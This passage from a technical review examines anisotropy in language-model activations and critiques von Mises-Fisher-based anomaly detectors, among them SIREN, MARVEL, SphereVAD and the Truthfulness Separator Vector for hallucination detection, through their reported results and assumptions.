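The example is an extreme case of anisotropy, the tendency of activations to cluster around a few directions. In 2019 Ethayarajh measured the cosines between randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and found that they averaged about 0.99 in GPT-2's last layer. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel found that most of the similarity came from a few outlier dimensions, entries that are unusually large or variable across many tokens. Rescaling every entry to the same mean and spread removed much of the distortion. Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions also affect ordinary tokens.

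In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal components account for a given share of the variance in newer models' activations at the positions of words in English sentences.

| Model | Width | Middle layer, 50% | Middle layer, 90% | Last layer, 50% | Last layer, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 118 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 1,925 |
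| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 452 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 11 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 35 | 1,119 |

In the middle layers of three of these models, a single component holds at least 90% of the variance. Li and Subramani link this concentration of variance to very large activation entries. The largest entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000 in the middle layers, while those in Llama-3-8B peaked at 30 to 40 in the last layers.

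That seems to contradict the −301 that Raman and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, probably because the two papers measured different tokens. Llama's tokeniser puts a special start token before the text, and the massive activation occurs there, so a study of word positions misses it. Qwen's tokeniser adds no start token, so the massive activation occurs at the first word of each sentence. The sentences averaged only 6.5 words, so many of the Qwen vectors came from first tokens. The same explanation fits GPT-2 and Pythia, which add no start token by default, and Gemma, which does.

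Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one token per text is enough to cause such a collapse. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. A single direction then accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token's activation is 100 times as long as each of 499 others, this fraction is 10,000/10,499, or about 95%, whatever directions the others point in.

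They also tested the cause directly by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the start token in Llama-3-8B. The start token's length stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths, no attention sink formed, and the entropy of the components stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Low entropy here means that one direction dominates. The collapse in the middle layers is therefore largely due to the start token.

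Ordinary tokens also contribute to anisotropy because they share a direction. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) averaged the activations in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the first 16 tokens of each document. From layer 2 to layer 28, the average vector was 33% to 44% as long as a typical activation. If all the activations had the same length, R̄ would be 0.33 to 0.44 and the average pairwise cosine would be only 0.11 to 0.19.

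Most neurons in Phi-2's MLP blocks are off most of the time, and Tuomi found that this shared direction keeps them off. Removing it at layer 10 increased the share of strongly active neurons about ninefold, while removing an equally large component along a random direction had little effect.

### Four assumptions and the evidence

A detector based on a single vMF distribution assumes that an activation's length carries no information, that the reference directions form one cluster, that the cluster spreads equally on all sides of its centre, and that the directions are independent samples.

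Length carries information. It distinguishes massive tokens from ordinary ones, and in the reasoning study described earlier it rose with the entropy of the model's output. Tuomi reports that when the prompt was a single repeated token, the number by which LayerNorm divides each vector rose 8- to 15-fold. A check on length alone would catch such a prompt, but so would a check on direction, because the average direction for the repeated token had a cosine of only 0.02 to 0.05 with the average for prose.

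In another case, neurons tune the language model's confidence by writing into directions that the final output map ignores. This lengthens the vector, so the final normalisation shrinks the vector's other components and the next-token probabilities become more even. Dividing by length keeps this signal, because the write also turns the vector. A directional detector loses information that changes only the length, and none of these studies measures how much of that information there is.

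The assumption of one cluster fails more clearly. In Phi-2, Tuomi compared the average direction of the normalised MLP inputs for prose with that for other text. The cosine was 0.97 to 0.98 for new prose but 0.76 to 0.84 for code, an angle of 33 to 41 degrees. If R̄ were 0.4 for both kinds of text and the cosine between their centres were 0.8, code would have an average cosine of 0.32 to the prose centre, compared with 0.40 for prose. At Phi-2's width of 2,560, this gap would be five standard deviations under the vMF model, so a detector fitted on prose could flag harmless code as highly anomalous.

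Subject matter separates activations too. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) found that exam questions from 14 school subjects formed distinct clusters across a model's layers. Finer groups, such as digits, word beginnings and word continuations, matter less. Each has its own average in Phi-2, but these groups account for only 2% to 4% of the variance around the overall mean.

Variance is not spread equally across components even in Llama, which fits that assumption best of the models in the table. In its middle layer, 240 of the 4,096 components hold half the variance, whereas equal spread would require well over a thousand. Unequal spread also makes the angles between unrelated vectors vary more. With equal spread in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated centred vectors has a standard deviation of 0.016. The variance shares that Li and Subramani report imply a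 standard deviation of at least 0.034, so thresholds from the vMF formula would be much too narrow.

Tuomi also measured how far dependence between tokens in a text extends, by removing the shared direction from eight consecutive tokens at layer 6 of Phi-2. Phi-2's predictions 32 tokens later still changed by 16% as much as its predictions within the edited tokens. Sampling every tenth token would therefore not give independent vectors.

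### Repairs

The easiest repair is to drop the first token, which loses almost no information because its direction is nearly the same for every input. The rule should also cover full stops and other tokens with massive entries, which the definition above can identify automatically. Counting the removed tokens is useful because repeated tokens can have unusually long activation vectors, so the filter might discard evidence of a strange prompt before the detector scores it.

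Deleting outlier entries from every token is riskier than dropping the start token, because it can remove information about the subject of the text. Roh and colleagues examined entry 334 of the activations in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on a biology question. Its value was 2,048 at the start token, where it reveals nothing about the subject, but it also reached 130 to 147 on words such as "biology" and "Krebs", well above its value on most other words.

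Such entries can also strongly affect the model's accuracy. Roh and colleagues set one entry at a time to zero in every layer and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each of 57 exam subjects. These drops averaged 51 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 15 in Gemma. Choosing the largest drop among thousands of entries exaggerates the effect when each subject has only 50 questions. This could explain much of Gemma's drop, but not Qwen's. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation is gentler than deleting entries, since it reduces their weight in the cosine but keeps their variation.

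Centring means subtracting the average activation, and it should come before the division by length. In the example with the shared entry of 1,000, centring removes that entry completely and restores the angle to about 90 degrees. The massive tokens have to be removed before the average is computed. If one token in 500 has an entry of 9,000 where the others average 0, the mean at that entry is 18. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token a new shared entry of −18, which raises their average cosine from 0 to 0.07.

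Centring activations on the reference set's own mean makes their directions largely cancel, so R̄ falls to nearly zero and a single vMF has no meaningful centre from which to measure angles. A one-class detector therefore needs a broad reference set, such as general web text, to supply the mean to subtract, and a narrower one, such as ordinary customer questions, to supply μ. The projection onto the subtracted direction is also worth keeping as a separate score. In layer 8 of Phi-2, it fell from 6.8 to 0.9 when the prompt was a repeated token.

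A further step is to remove the top principal components. If the data still includes the first tokens, the top component may only separate them from the rest, and removing it does little more than dropping those tokens would. Once those tokens are gone, the top components may reflect subject matter. Removing them then helps if a change of subject should not count as an anomaly and hurts if it should. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2024) notes that studies have mostly tested this method on word similarity, which is weak evidence that it helps with anomaly detection.

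Whitening rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, which satisfies the assumption of equal spread, at least for the reference set. It needs a lot of data. After centring, 200 vectors vary in at most 199 of 4,096 directions, so the calculation requires adding artificial variance to the rest. Whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise. The length of a whitened vector is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, a standard anomaly score, so dividing by length afterwards discards that score.

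A mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions can model separate clusters for prose, code and different subjects, but each component still assumes equal spread in every direction around its own centre. Combining the mixture with a milder correction for unequal spread is more promising than using either alone.

### Evidence from text embeddings

*Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi, ACL 2026) is the most direct test of whether such corrections help anomaly detection. It studies a two-stage method in which a pretrained embedding model turns each text into a vector and a standard anomaly detector scores the vector. Most of its experiments use the classification tasks of MTEB, a large benchmark for embeddings, converted into anomaly detection tasks.

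Detection improved with embedding models trained to place similar texts close together, whose vectors also have a geometry better suited to distance-based detectors. It also improved significantly with a simple processing step after the embedding, which adapts the vectors to the assumptions of the classical detectors. These results fit with *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark of ten detectors on various embeddings, in which embedding quality mattered most and deep detectors did no better than nearest neighbours.

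Both studies concern embeddings of whole texts, not the hidden activations of a model generating an answer. The gain could be larger for hidden activations, which have not gone through similarity training and so have more distortion to correct. It could also be smaller if the correction suppresses the directions that reveal a false answer or a harmful request. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare raw, centred and whitened activations from the same layer on the same anomalies, with the massive tokens removed from all three.

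## SIREN and SphereVAD, detectors for images and video

Researchers can train a network to produce the round clusters that ordinary language models lack. *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) did this for object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a photograph. SphereVAD, a video detector from May 2026, applies a score derived from the vMF distribution to a model trained without that distribution. Both papers report large gains, but their comparisons suggest that little of the gain comes from the vMF density itself.

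### SIREN

An object detector that knows 20 classes may confidently label a camel as a horse. SIREN aims to flag the camel as unfamiliar. It adds a small network that converts the detector's 256 features for each object into a unit vector r with 16 or 64 entries. Every known class c has a mean direction μ_c and its own concentration κ_c. SIREN then adds this term to the detector's usual training loss:

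L = −log [ c_d(κ_y) exp(κ_y μ_yᵀr) / Σ_c c_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_cᵀr) ]

Here y is the correct class, and the sum runs over all known classes. The fraction is the probability of the correct class if the classes are equally common and each follows a vMF distribution. Training can raise this probability by moving r towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres, which gathers each class into a cluster.

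Training also updates the centres and concentrations. Each centre μ_c is a running average, rescaled to length 1, that gives 95% weight to the old centre and 5% to the new vector. Each concentration κ_c starts at 10, and gradient descent adjusts it along with the network's weights. The loss rewards separation between classes, so a low loss does not show that the vectors within a class follow a vMF distribution.

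For a new object, the score is the highest density that any class assigns to it:

S(r) = max_c c_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_cᵀr)

A low score marks the object as unfamiliar. SIREN needs labels for the known classes but no examples of unfamiliar objects.

κ affects how new vectors rank when there are several classes, but not when there is only one. In 16 dimensions, for example, a cosine of 0.6 to the centre of a loose class (κ = 10) gives a density about 31 times higher than the same cosine to the centre of a tight class (κ = 40), because members of the tight class rarely lie that far from its centre.

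Du and colleagues compared the learned κ values with values computed from the standard formula on the finished clusters. The AUROC was 0.761 with the learned values and 0.730 with the formula's, and they attribute the gap to the formula's imprecision. But for R̄ = 0.9 in 16 dimensions, the formula gives about 72.0 and the exact solution is about 71.6, an error that seems far too small to matter. A likelier reason is that training chose κ to separate the classes, so the learned κ is a tuned setting rather than a measurement of the classes' spread.

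The table gives AUROCs for telling known objects from unfamiliar ones in MS-COCO, a large photo collection. Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN are object detectors. VOS is an earlier method that fits Gaussian distributions to the classes and trains on artificial outliers drawn from them.

| Score | Training | Deformable DETR, everyday objects | Deformable DETR, road scenes | Faster R-CNN, everyday objects |
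|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | ordinary | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| VOS | Gaussian outliers | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| vMF density | SIREN | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | SIREN | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the first column, the vMF score beats the Mahalanobis distance by 0.26. But the two scores use different features, since Du and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance on a network trained without the vMF loss. The nearest-neighbour rows isolate the effect of training because they apply the same scoring method to different features. SIREN's training raises the nearest-neighbour results by 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03.

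On SIREN's own features, distance to the nearest training examples beats the vMF density in every column, although it requires no assumption about the shape of the clusters. With ordinary features, the same distance still matches or slightly beats SIREN's vMF density in the second and third columns. The vMF model is therefore useful here mainly as a training target.

### MARVEL and classes of unequal size

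Rare classes are hard to model this way because a few examples do not determine a cluster well. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, address this problem in images of retinas, skin lesions and colon tissue, where the most common class has 50 times as many training images as the rarest. They replace the usual class score, κ_c μ_cᵀx, with

ℓ_c(x) = log c_d(κ_c) − log c_d(‖κ_c μ_c + x‖)

This measures how much the normalising constant changes when one adds x to κ_c μ_c. Anudeep and Sundaresan prove that the score approaches the plain cosine as κ_c grows, and they argue that it allows curved boundaries between classes at lower concentrations. For any one class, however, the score depends on x only through its cosine to μ_c, and it rises with that cosine. If two classes have the same κ, the boundary between them is therefore still where the two cosines are equal, so the new score can curve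 a boundary only between classes with different concentrations.

MARVEL averages three of these classifiers, whose losses favour rare classes to different degrees. It adds a linear "outlier expert", which learns to distinguish the medical images from everyday photographs in ImageNet. The classifiers also have an extra class for these photographs, so MARVEL, unlike SIREN, trains on labelled examples of abnormal inputs.

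Averaged over five kinds of unfamiliar image, MARVEL's AUROC was 0.91 for retinas, 0.87 for skin and 0.90 for colon tissue. The best competing method on each dataset reached 0.87, 0.82 and 0.83. These averages include everyday photographs from a different collection, on which MARVEL scored almost exactly 1. On diseases or tissue types absent from training, the case a doctor would care about most, it scored only 0.60, 0.54 and 0.69.

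Replacing a plain vMF classifier with the new one raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 on retinas and from 0.82 to 0.86 on skin, but made almost no difference on colon tissue. Removing the outlier expert lowered the average AUROC by 0.09 to 0.11 on all three datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance on MARVEL's features reached only about 0.7, far below the score that uses the outlier examples. These results support using labelled outliers at least as much as they support using the vMF distribution.

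### SphereVAD's features and centring

*SphereVAD* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for fights, crimes and accidents in video without changing any model weights. It gives Qwen3.5, a language model that also accepts images, four frames at a time and instructions to decide whether something abnormal is happening. The detector uses the last token's hidden activation at layer 31 of 32 instead of the model's written answer. It scales this activation, a vector with 4,096 entries, to unit length.

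The resulting unit vectors all lie within a cone of about 13 degrees. To spread them out, Huang and colleagues centre them at their Fréchet mean, the point on the sphere with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data, measured along the surface. The calculation starts from the ordinary mean direction, averages the arcs from there to all the points, moves by that average and repeats until it converges, which took at most three rounds. For points this close together, the Fréchet mean is almost identical to the mean direction.

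SphereVAD then represents each vector by the direction of the arc that leads to it from the Fréchet mean m. Huang and colleagues compute this with a logarithmic map, which converts points on a sphere into arrows on a flat surface touching it at m, and rescale each arrow to length 1. If x lies at an angle θ from m, the result is

(x − cos θ · m) / sin θ

This is x with its component along m removed, rescaled to length 1, so a subtraction and a division give the same vector as the logarithmic map.

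Centring greatly enlarges small angles. Two vectors that each lie 2 degrees from m, in perpendicular directions, are 2.8 degrees apart before centring and 90 degrees apart afterwards. Centring also enlarges the noise. For each clip in one dataset, Huang and colleagues subtracted the distance to the abnormal examples from the distance to the normal ones. Centring increased the gap between the two classes on this measure from 2.7 to 27.8 degrees, but it also increased the spread from 1.7 to 17.1 degrees, so the ratio of gap to spread hardly changed, from 1.59 to 1.63.

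They also prove that centring never brings the centres of two vMF classes closer together. This does not guarantee better detection, because in their idealised model centring always moves the centres to exactly opposite points, even if they began 0.1 degrees apart and the classes overlapped almost completely.

A second argument for centring, that it aligns SphereVAD's synthetic reference images with real footage, is doubtful, although centring did improve detection in practice. The mean directions of the two sources differ by 5 to 8 degrees, and the same proof implies that centring them at a shared mean also sends their centres to opposite points. Subtracting a separate mean from each source would align them more directly.

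### SphereVAD's score and its other steps

SphereVAD groups its reference examples into 10 to 18 normal clusters and 12 to 20 abnormal ones, depending on the dataset. It measures the angle from a new clip to the nearest normal centre, θ_norm, and to the nearest abnormal centre, θ_abn. The score is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(θ_norm − θ_abn)))

Huang and colleagues call this a vMF likelihood ratio. But when concentrations are equal, the vMF ratio depends on the difference between cosines, not angles, and the two differences can rank clips in opposite orders. Suppose one clip is 60 degrees from the nearest normal centre and 50 from the nearest abnormal one, while another is 100 degrees from the nearest normal centre and 91 from the nearest abnormal one. The first clip is more abnormal by angle (a difference of 10 degrees against 9), but the second is more abnormal by cosine (0.156 against 0.143).

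SphereVAD also uses a single κ for all the clusters and sets it by hand. Changing κ does not alter the order of the clips at this stage. It matters later because SphereVAD squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1 before smoothing them over time, which limits the influence of extreme values.

Two further steps use information from other clips. Scene attention mixes each clip's vector with those of similar-looking clips, including clips from other videos. Geodesic pulling then adjusts the vectors of clips with scores near 0.5. It uses similar-looking clips from the same video to decide whether each clip is normal or abnormal, and moves the clip's vector along the sphere towards the corresponding centre.

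Huang and colleagues tested SphereVAD on XD-Violence, which covers six kinds of violence, on UCF-Crime, which contains surveillance footage of 13 kinds of crime, and on UBnormal, a set of computer-generated scenes. The XD-Violence column gives average precision, which summarises the share of flagged frames that are truly abnormal as the threshold falls. The other two columns give AUROCs. Each row adds one step to the row above.

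| Step | XD-Violence | UCF-Crime | UBnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred vectors, Euclidean distances | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.711 |
| Centring | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.755 |
| vMF score | 0.825 | 0.817 | 0.760 |
| Scene attention | 0.852 | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Geodesic pulling | 0.870 | 0.864 | not used |

The vMF score adds about 0.005 on each dataset, 4% to 9% of the total improvement over the first row. Huang and colleagues do not give confidence intervals, so this small gain is uncertain. In the full system, the vMF score beats Euclidean scoring by more, 0.014 on XD-Violence and 0.016 on UCF-Crime, probably in part because the pulling step uses the scores to choose which clips to move.

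On XD-Violence, much of the improvement over earlier work is present before any spherical step. The two best earlier training-free methods, VERA and PANDA, had average precisions of 0.705 and 0.702, while the uncentred vectors already reach 0.802. Asking Qwen3.5 directly how abnormal each clip was gave only 0.587, so the model's activations contain information that its written answers do not.

### What "training-free" means

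SphereVAD uses about 2,000 labelled synthetic images to define what counts as abnormal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote roughly 1,000 pairs of scene descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each description into a picture with four frames. The two pictures in a pair show the same people in the same place, but only one shows an abnormal event. For example, two people put documents in an office safe in one picture and take part in an armed robbery in the other. This pairing helps keep differences in lighting and scenery out of the comparison.

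The images cover violence, crime, traffic accidents, personal emergencies, environmental incidents and public misconduct. Huang and colleagues write that the detector never receives these category names, only the labels "normal" and "abnormal". However, the prompt they print for Qwen3.5 lists all six and limits anomalies to them.

SphereVAD is "training-free" only in that it uses no gradient descent. It still uses labelled examples of both classes to fit cluster centres and to select layer 31. This makes it a two-class detector, but the ablations do not compare it with a linear classifier trained on the same 2,000 images. On another dataset, ShanghaiTech, Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the centred vectors, using one label per training video, and the AUROC rose from 0.861 to 0.964.

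The full system also needs the unlabelled test videos to compute the Fréchet mean and compare scenes. A live version that uses only the synthetic images and scores each clip separately reached 0.814, 0.783 and 0.716 on the three datasets. PANDA scored higher on UCF-Crime (0.849) and UBnormal (0.758).

SphereVAD's scores also depend on its settings. Huang and colleagues searched for the best numbers of clusters by measuring performance on each benchmark, which requires that benchmark's labels. With the same configuration on every dataset, SphereVAD scored 0.857, 0.834 and 0.723, again below PANDA on the last two.

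### Is one concentration parameter enough?

In *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (January 2026), Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues argue that a vMF distribution compresses high-dimensional data too weakly because it has a single concentration parameter. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Their version pushes the vectors of normal images towards one point on a sphere and scores a new image by its average distance to the three nearest training vectors.

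Describing a position on a sphere in n dimensions takes n − 1 angles. Ascarate and colleagues equate the vMF approach with shrinking only the first, the angle from the centre, while their method shrinks all of them. For small angles, multiplying the first by a factor f multiplies the volume of the occupied region by f^(n−1), and multiplying every angle by f multiplies the volume by f^(n(n−1)/2). At n = 20, shrinking only the first angle by 10% leaves 14% of the volume, while shrinking every angle by 10% leaves about two billionths.

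The full compression had higher AUROCs in all their comparisons with the vMF version:

| Normal images | Anomalies | vMF version | All angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mars rover photographs | unusual terrain and objects | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Ordinary galaxies | odd galaxies | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, similar objects | 0.774 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-10 | five very different datasets | 0.798 | 0.918 |
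| Imagenette | closely related classes | 0.664 | 0.683 |

The volume argument is weaker than it looks, because a single κ can make a cluster as tight as desired. As the first angle shrinks, a vector approaches the centre whatever its other angles are. To match the two-billionths volume at n = 20, the vMF version needs only to cut its one angle by 65% instead of 10%. The full version also has a separate penalty for every angle, so its total penalty may simply have been stronger. A fairer test would strengthen the vMF penalty until both clusters were equally tight.

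SIREN's results also count against the claim that one κ is too weak. Its training, with one κ per class, raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.78. Increasing the sphere's dimension from 16 to 80 lowered the trained result only from 0.782 to 0.768, although language models typically use many more than 80 dimensions. Ascarate and colleagues concede that CIDER, an earlier method with vMF clusters, beats theirs on images very different from the training set, which they credit to CIDER's contrastive training.

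The vMF assumes equal spread in every direction, which may be why nearest-neighbour distance beats the vMF density on SIREN's features. SphereVAD does not compress its features, so its results can't be used to test the claim about compression. They do show that one round cluster per class is too simple, since using a single centre for either the normal or the abnormal class lowered the score by about 0.03 to 0.05.

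### Applying these methods to text

A language model learns to predict the next token, and this objective does not group true answers or harmless prompts into separate clusters. A language model as released therefore lacks SIREN's main benefit. An analyst could add it by training a small network on the model's activations with SIREN's loss, but this requires labelled groups of text. Fitting a vMF density to the original activations would be closer to SphereVAD, where the vMF score contributed very little.

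SphereVAD's other methods transfer more easily, because its vectors already come from inside a language model. Centring and multiple clusters work on text activations unchanged. Paired examples could work too. With a true and a false answer to the same question, for instance, the difference between the two activations would reflect truth more than subject matter.

Centring may help less with text. SphereVAD gives every clip the same instructions and ends every input with the same token, which probably explains much of the 13-degree cone. Ordinary prompts vary far more, although an analyst could recreate these conditions by ending every text with the same question. Anomalies in text may also be harder to detect. A fight is visible in the frames, and SphereVAD's prompt asks about it directly, whereas a false answer can be almost identical to a true one.

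## The Truthfulness Separator Vector for detecting hallucinations

SIREN trained an image network to form round clusters. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Adding a single learned vector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), to a model's hidden activations pushes true and false answers into separate clusters. The detector then scores a new answer with one vMF distribution per cluster. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the detector reaches an AUROC of 0.842 with only 32 labelled training answers.

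### Training the vector

The language model first answers a question in the usual way. The detector then runs the model again on the question and answer together, and changes every token's activation at one early layer:

h ← h + λv

Here v is the learned vector, with d entries, and λ = 5 sets its strength. The later layers process the altered activations. The detector takes the last token's activation after the final layer and divides it by its length, which gives a unit vector r. The probability that the answer is true is

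p = exp(κ μ_Tᵀr) / (exp(κ μ_Tᵀr) + exp(κ μ_Hᵀr))

where μ_T and μ_H are the centres for truthful and hallucinated answers. This is SIREN's formula with two classes and one shared κ, so the normalising constants cancel. Gradient descent adjusts v to raise the probability of the correct labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Each centre is a running average that gives 99% weight to its old value at every update.

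Adding the same vector v to every activation does not by itself separate true answers from false ones, because the difference between any two activations stays the same. If the later layers were linear, v would shift both classes equally at the output too, so the separation must come from the nonlinear parts of those layers. Adding v changes which MLP neurons switch on and which tokens attend to each other, and this can amplify differences between true and false answers that the model already represents.

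Park and colleagues fix κ at 10, which performed best of five values on validation data. This value can't describe the real spread of the activations. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a vMF distribution with a κ of 10 is almost uniform, with an average cosine to its centre of 0.002. Even if two such distributions had exactly opposite centres, the best possible detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.59. In practice, κ controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect training.

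### Provisional labels by optimal transport

After 20 passes over the labelled answers, the method assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled ones by solving a transport problem. It divides one unit of probability for each unlabelled answer between the two classes, with a larger penalty for probability assigned to a class that the current detector rates as less likely. The totals must match the class proportions in the labelled set, which stops the detector from putting nearly every answer in one class. If 20 of the 32 labelled answers are true, for example, 62.5% of the total probability must go to the truthful class.

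An extra entropy term makes the problem quick to solve. Solving it means raising each probability to the 20th power and then rescaling the results until the totals match. Before rescaling, an answer with a 55% probability of being true gets odds of about 55 to 1, so the provisional labels are much closer to 0 or 1 than the detector's probabilities.

The method keeps the 128 answers whose provisional labels agree best with those probabilities and trains for another 20 passes. For Llama-3.1-8B, 95% of the selected labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The procedure also tolerates labeling errors, since the TruthfulQA result fell only from 0.842 to 0.813 when Park and colleagues flipped labels until a quarter were wrong.

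### Results

The table gives AUROCs for two models on four question sets. SciQ covers science, and NQ Open covers general knowledge. SAPLMA, an earlier method, trains a small neural network on ordinary activations, and here it uses labels for every training answer. TSV uses 32 labelled answers on TruthfulQA and 64 on the other sets.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
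| Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TSV, few labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TSV, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAPLMA, all labels | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TSV, few labels | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TSV, all labels | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.762 |

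With 32 labelled answers, TSV comes close to its fully labelled version and beats SAPLMA in seven of eight cases. But that count excludes another 100 labelled answers that Park and colleagues used to choose the layer for each dataset. The TruthfulQA test set is also small, at about 204 questions (a quarter of 817), so an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 if half the answers are false. The reported margin of 0.002 covers only the variation between random seeds.

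The labels are doubtful. An answer counts as true if BLEURT, an automatic measure of text similarity, rates it close enough to a reference answer. *CrossHallu* (2026) rejects this measure because it handles paraphrases, partial answers and TruthfulQA's misconceptions poorly. When Park and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, TSV's result for Llama on TruthfulQA fell to 0.751, still above SAPLMA's 0.707. Its result for Qwen hardly changed, at 0.872.

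The ablations suggest that the layer where the vector is added matters more than the exact form of the intervention. Layers 4 to 10 worked best in Llama, and adding the vector to the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output made little difference. Park and colleagues also trained LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, in the same framework. It reached 0.836 on TruthfulQA, about the same as TSV, but needed 3.4 million trainable parameters instead of about 4,000.

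A vector trained on TruthfulQA reached 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so the change between them is fairly mild. Later papers that used TSV as a baseline found lower performance in other settings. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports averages of 71 to 74 out of 100 on four models, and *TPA* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.771 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn that differences in models, prompts and decoding make such results hard to compare.

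A detector can also do well on RAGTruth without recognising falsehood, because hallucination rates differ between tasks. According to figures in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), LLaMA-2 13B hallucinated in 31% of its summaries but in 95% of its texts written from structured data. If the benchmark's three tasks were equally common, ranking this model's answers by task alone would give an AUROC of about 0.79.

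### The check on activation lengths

Park and colleagues justify the vMF model by measuring the lengths of the last-token activations after the final RMSNorm. The lengths were about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the activations differ mainly in direction, which a vMF distribution can describe.

The similar lengths mostly follow from the architecture, since RMSNorm and its gain place every activation on an ellipsoid. The measurements show that the activations occupy a part of the ellipsoid where the length varies little. Dividing by length therefore changes them only slightly.

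Other evidence supports ignoring length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Classifiers trained on unit-length activations were about as accurate as those trained on the original activations, and classifiers trained on length alone were close to chance.

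But none of this shows that the directions follow a vMF distribution. As with nGPT, vectors of equal length can be distributed over the sphere in many ways. The length check also used the model without v, whereas the detector applies its vMF distributions to activations that v has changed. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a related detector for machine-written text, examines directions and estimates κ for each class.

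### Performance without the vector

The unsteered activations of true and false answers overlap heavily in a two-dimensional plot of TruthfulQA. Park and colleagues tested the detector without v, updating only the two centres. Its AUROC was 0.522 on TruthfulQA and between 0.508 and 0.541 on the other sets. Adding v raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.809, and using the provisional labels as well raised it to 0.842.

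The method therefore creates the clusters that it then measures. This is legitimate for detection because the test answers were not used in training, but success on these answers is not evidence that a language model's activations naturally form two vMF clusters.

The test without v is also weak evidence about how much information the unsteered activations contain. The centres start at random directions, and an update with 99% weight on the old value can turn a centre by at most 0.6 degrees. With one update per pass, as in the published algorithm, a centre turns by less than 12 degrees in the first 20 passes. The detector was comparing activations with two nearly random directions, so an AUROC near 0.5 is unsurprising. SAPLMA's 0.782 on unsteered activations shows that they contain useful information. Setting each centre to the average of its class would have been a fairer test.

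### The hallucination signal as a mean shift

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a test much closer to this, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. Each dataset supplies factual and hallucinated examples, which the model reads but does not write. For each model and dataset, they averaged each class's activations at the last token. The difference between the two averages is the mean shift, δ. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all nine combinations.

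| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, linear discriminant analysis with a stabilised covariance estimate | 0.920 |
| All directions, regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| All directions except δ | 0.499 |

The result in the last row follows largely from the mathematics of removing δ, so it does not show that the whole signal lies along one direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if two classes have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Removing δ makes the averages equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear classifier fitted to optimality after such a step must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its fitting data. Lee and colleagues estimated δ on training data and tested on other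 data, which explains the small departure from 0.5. A nonlinear classifier might still find a signal after δ is removed.

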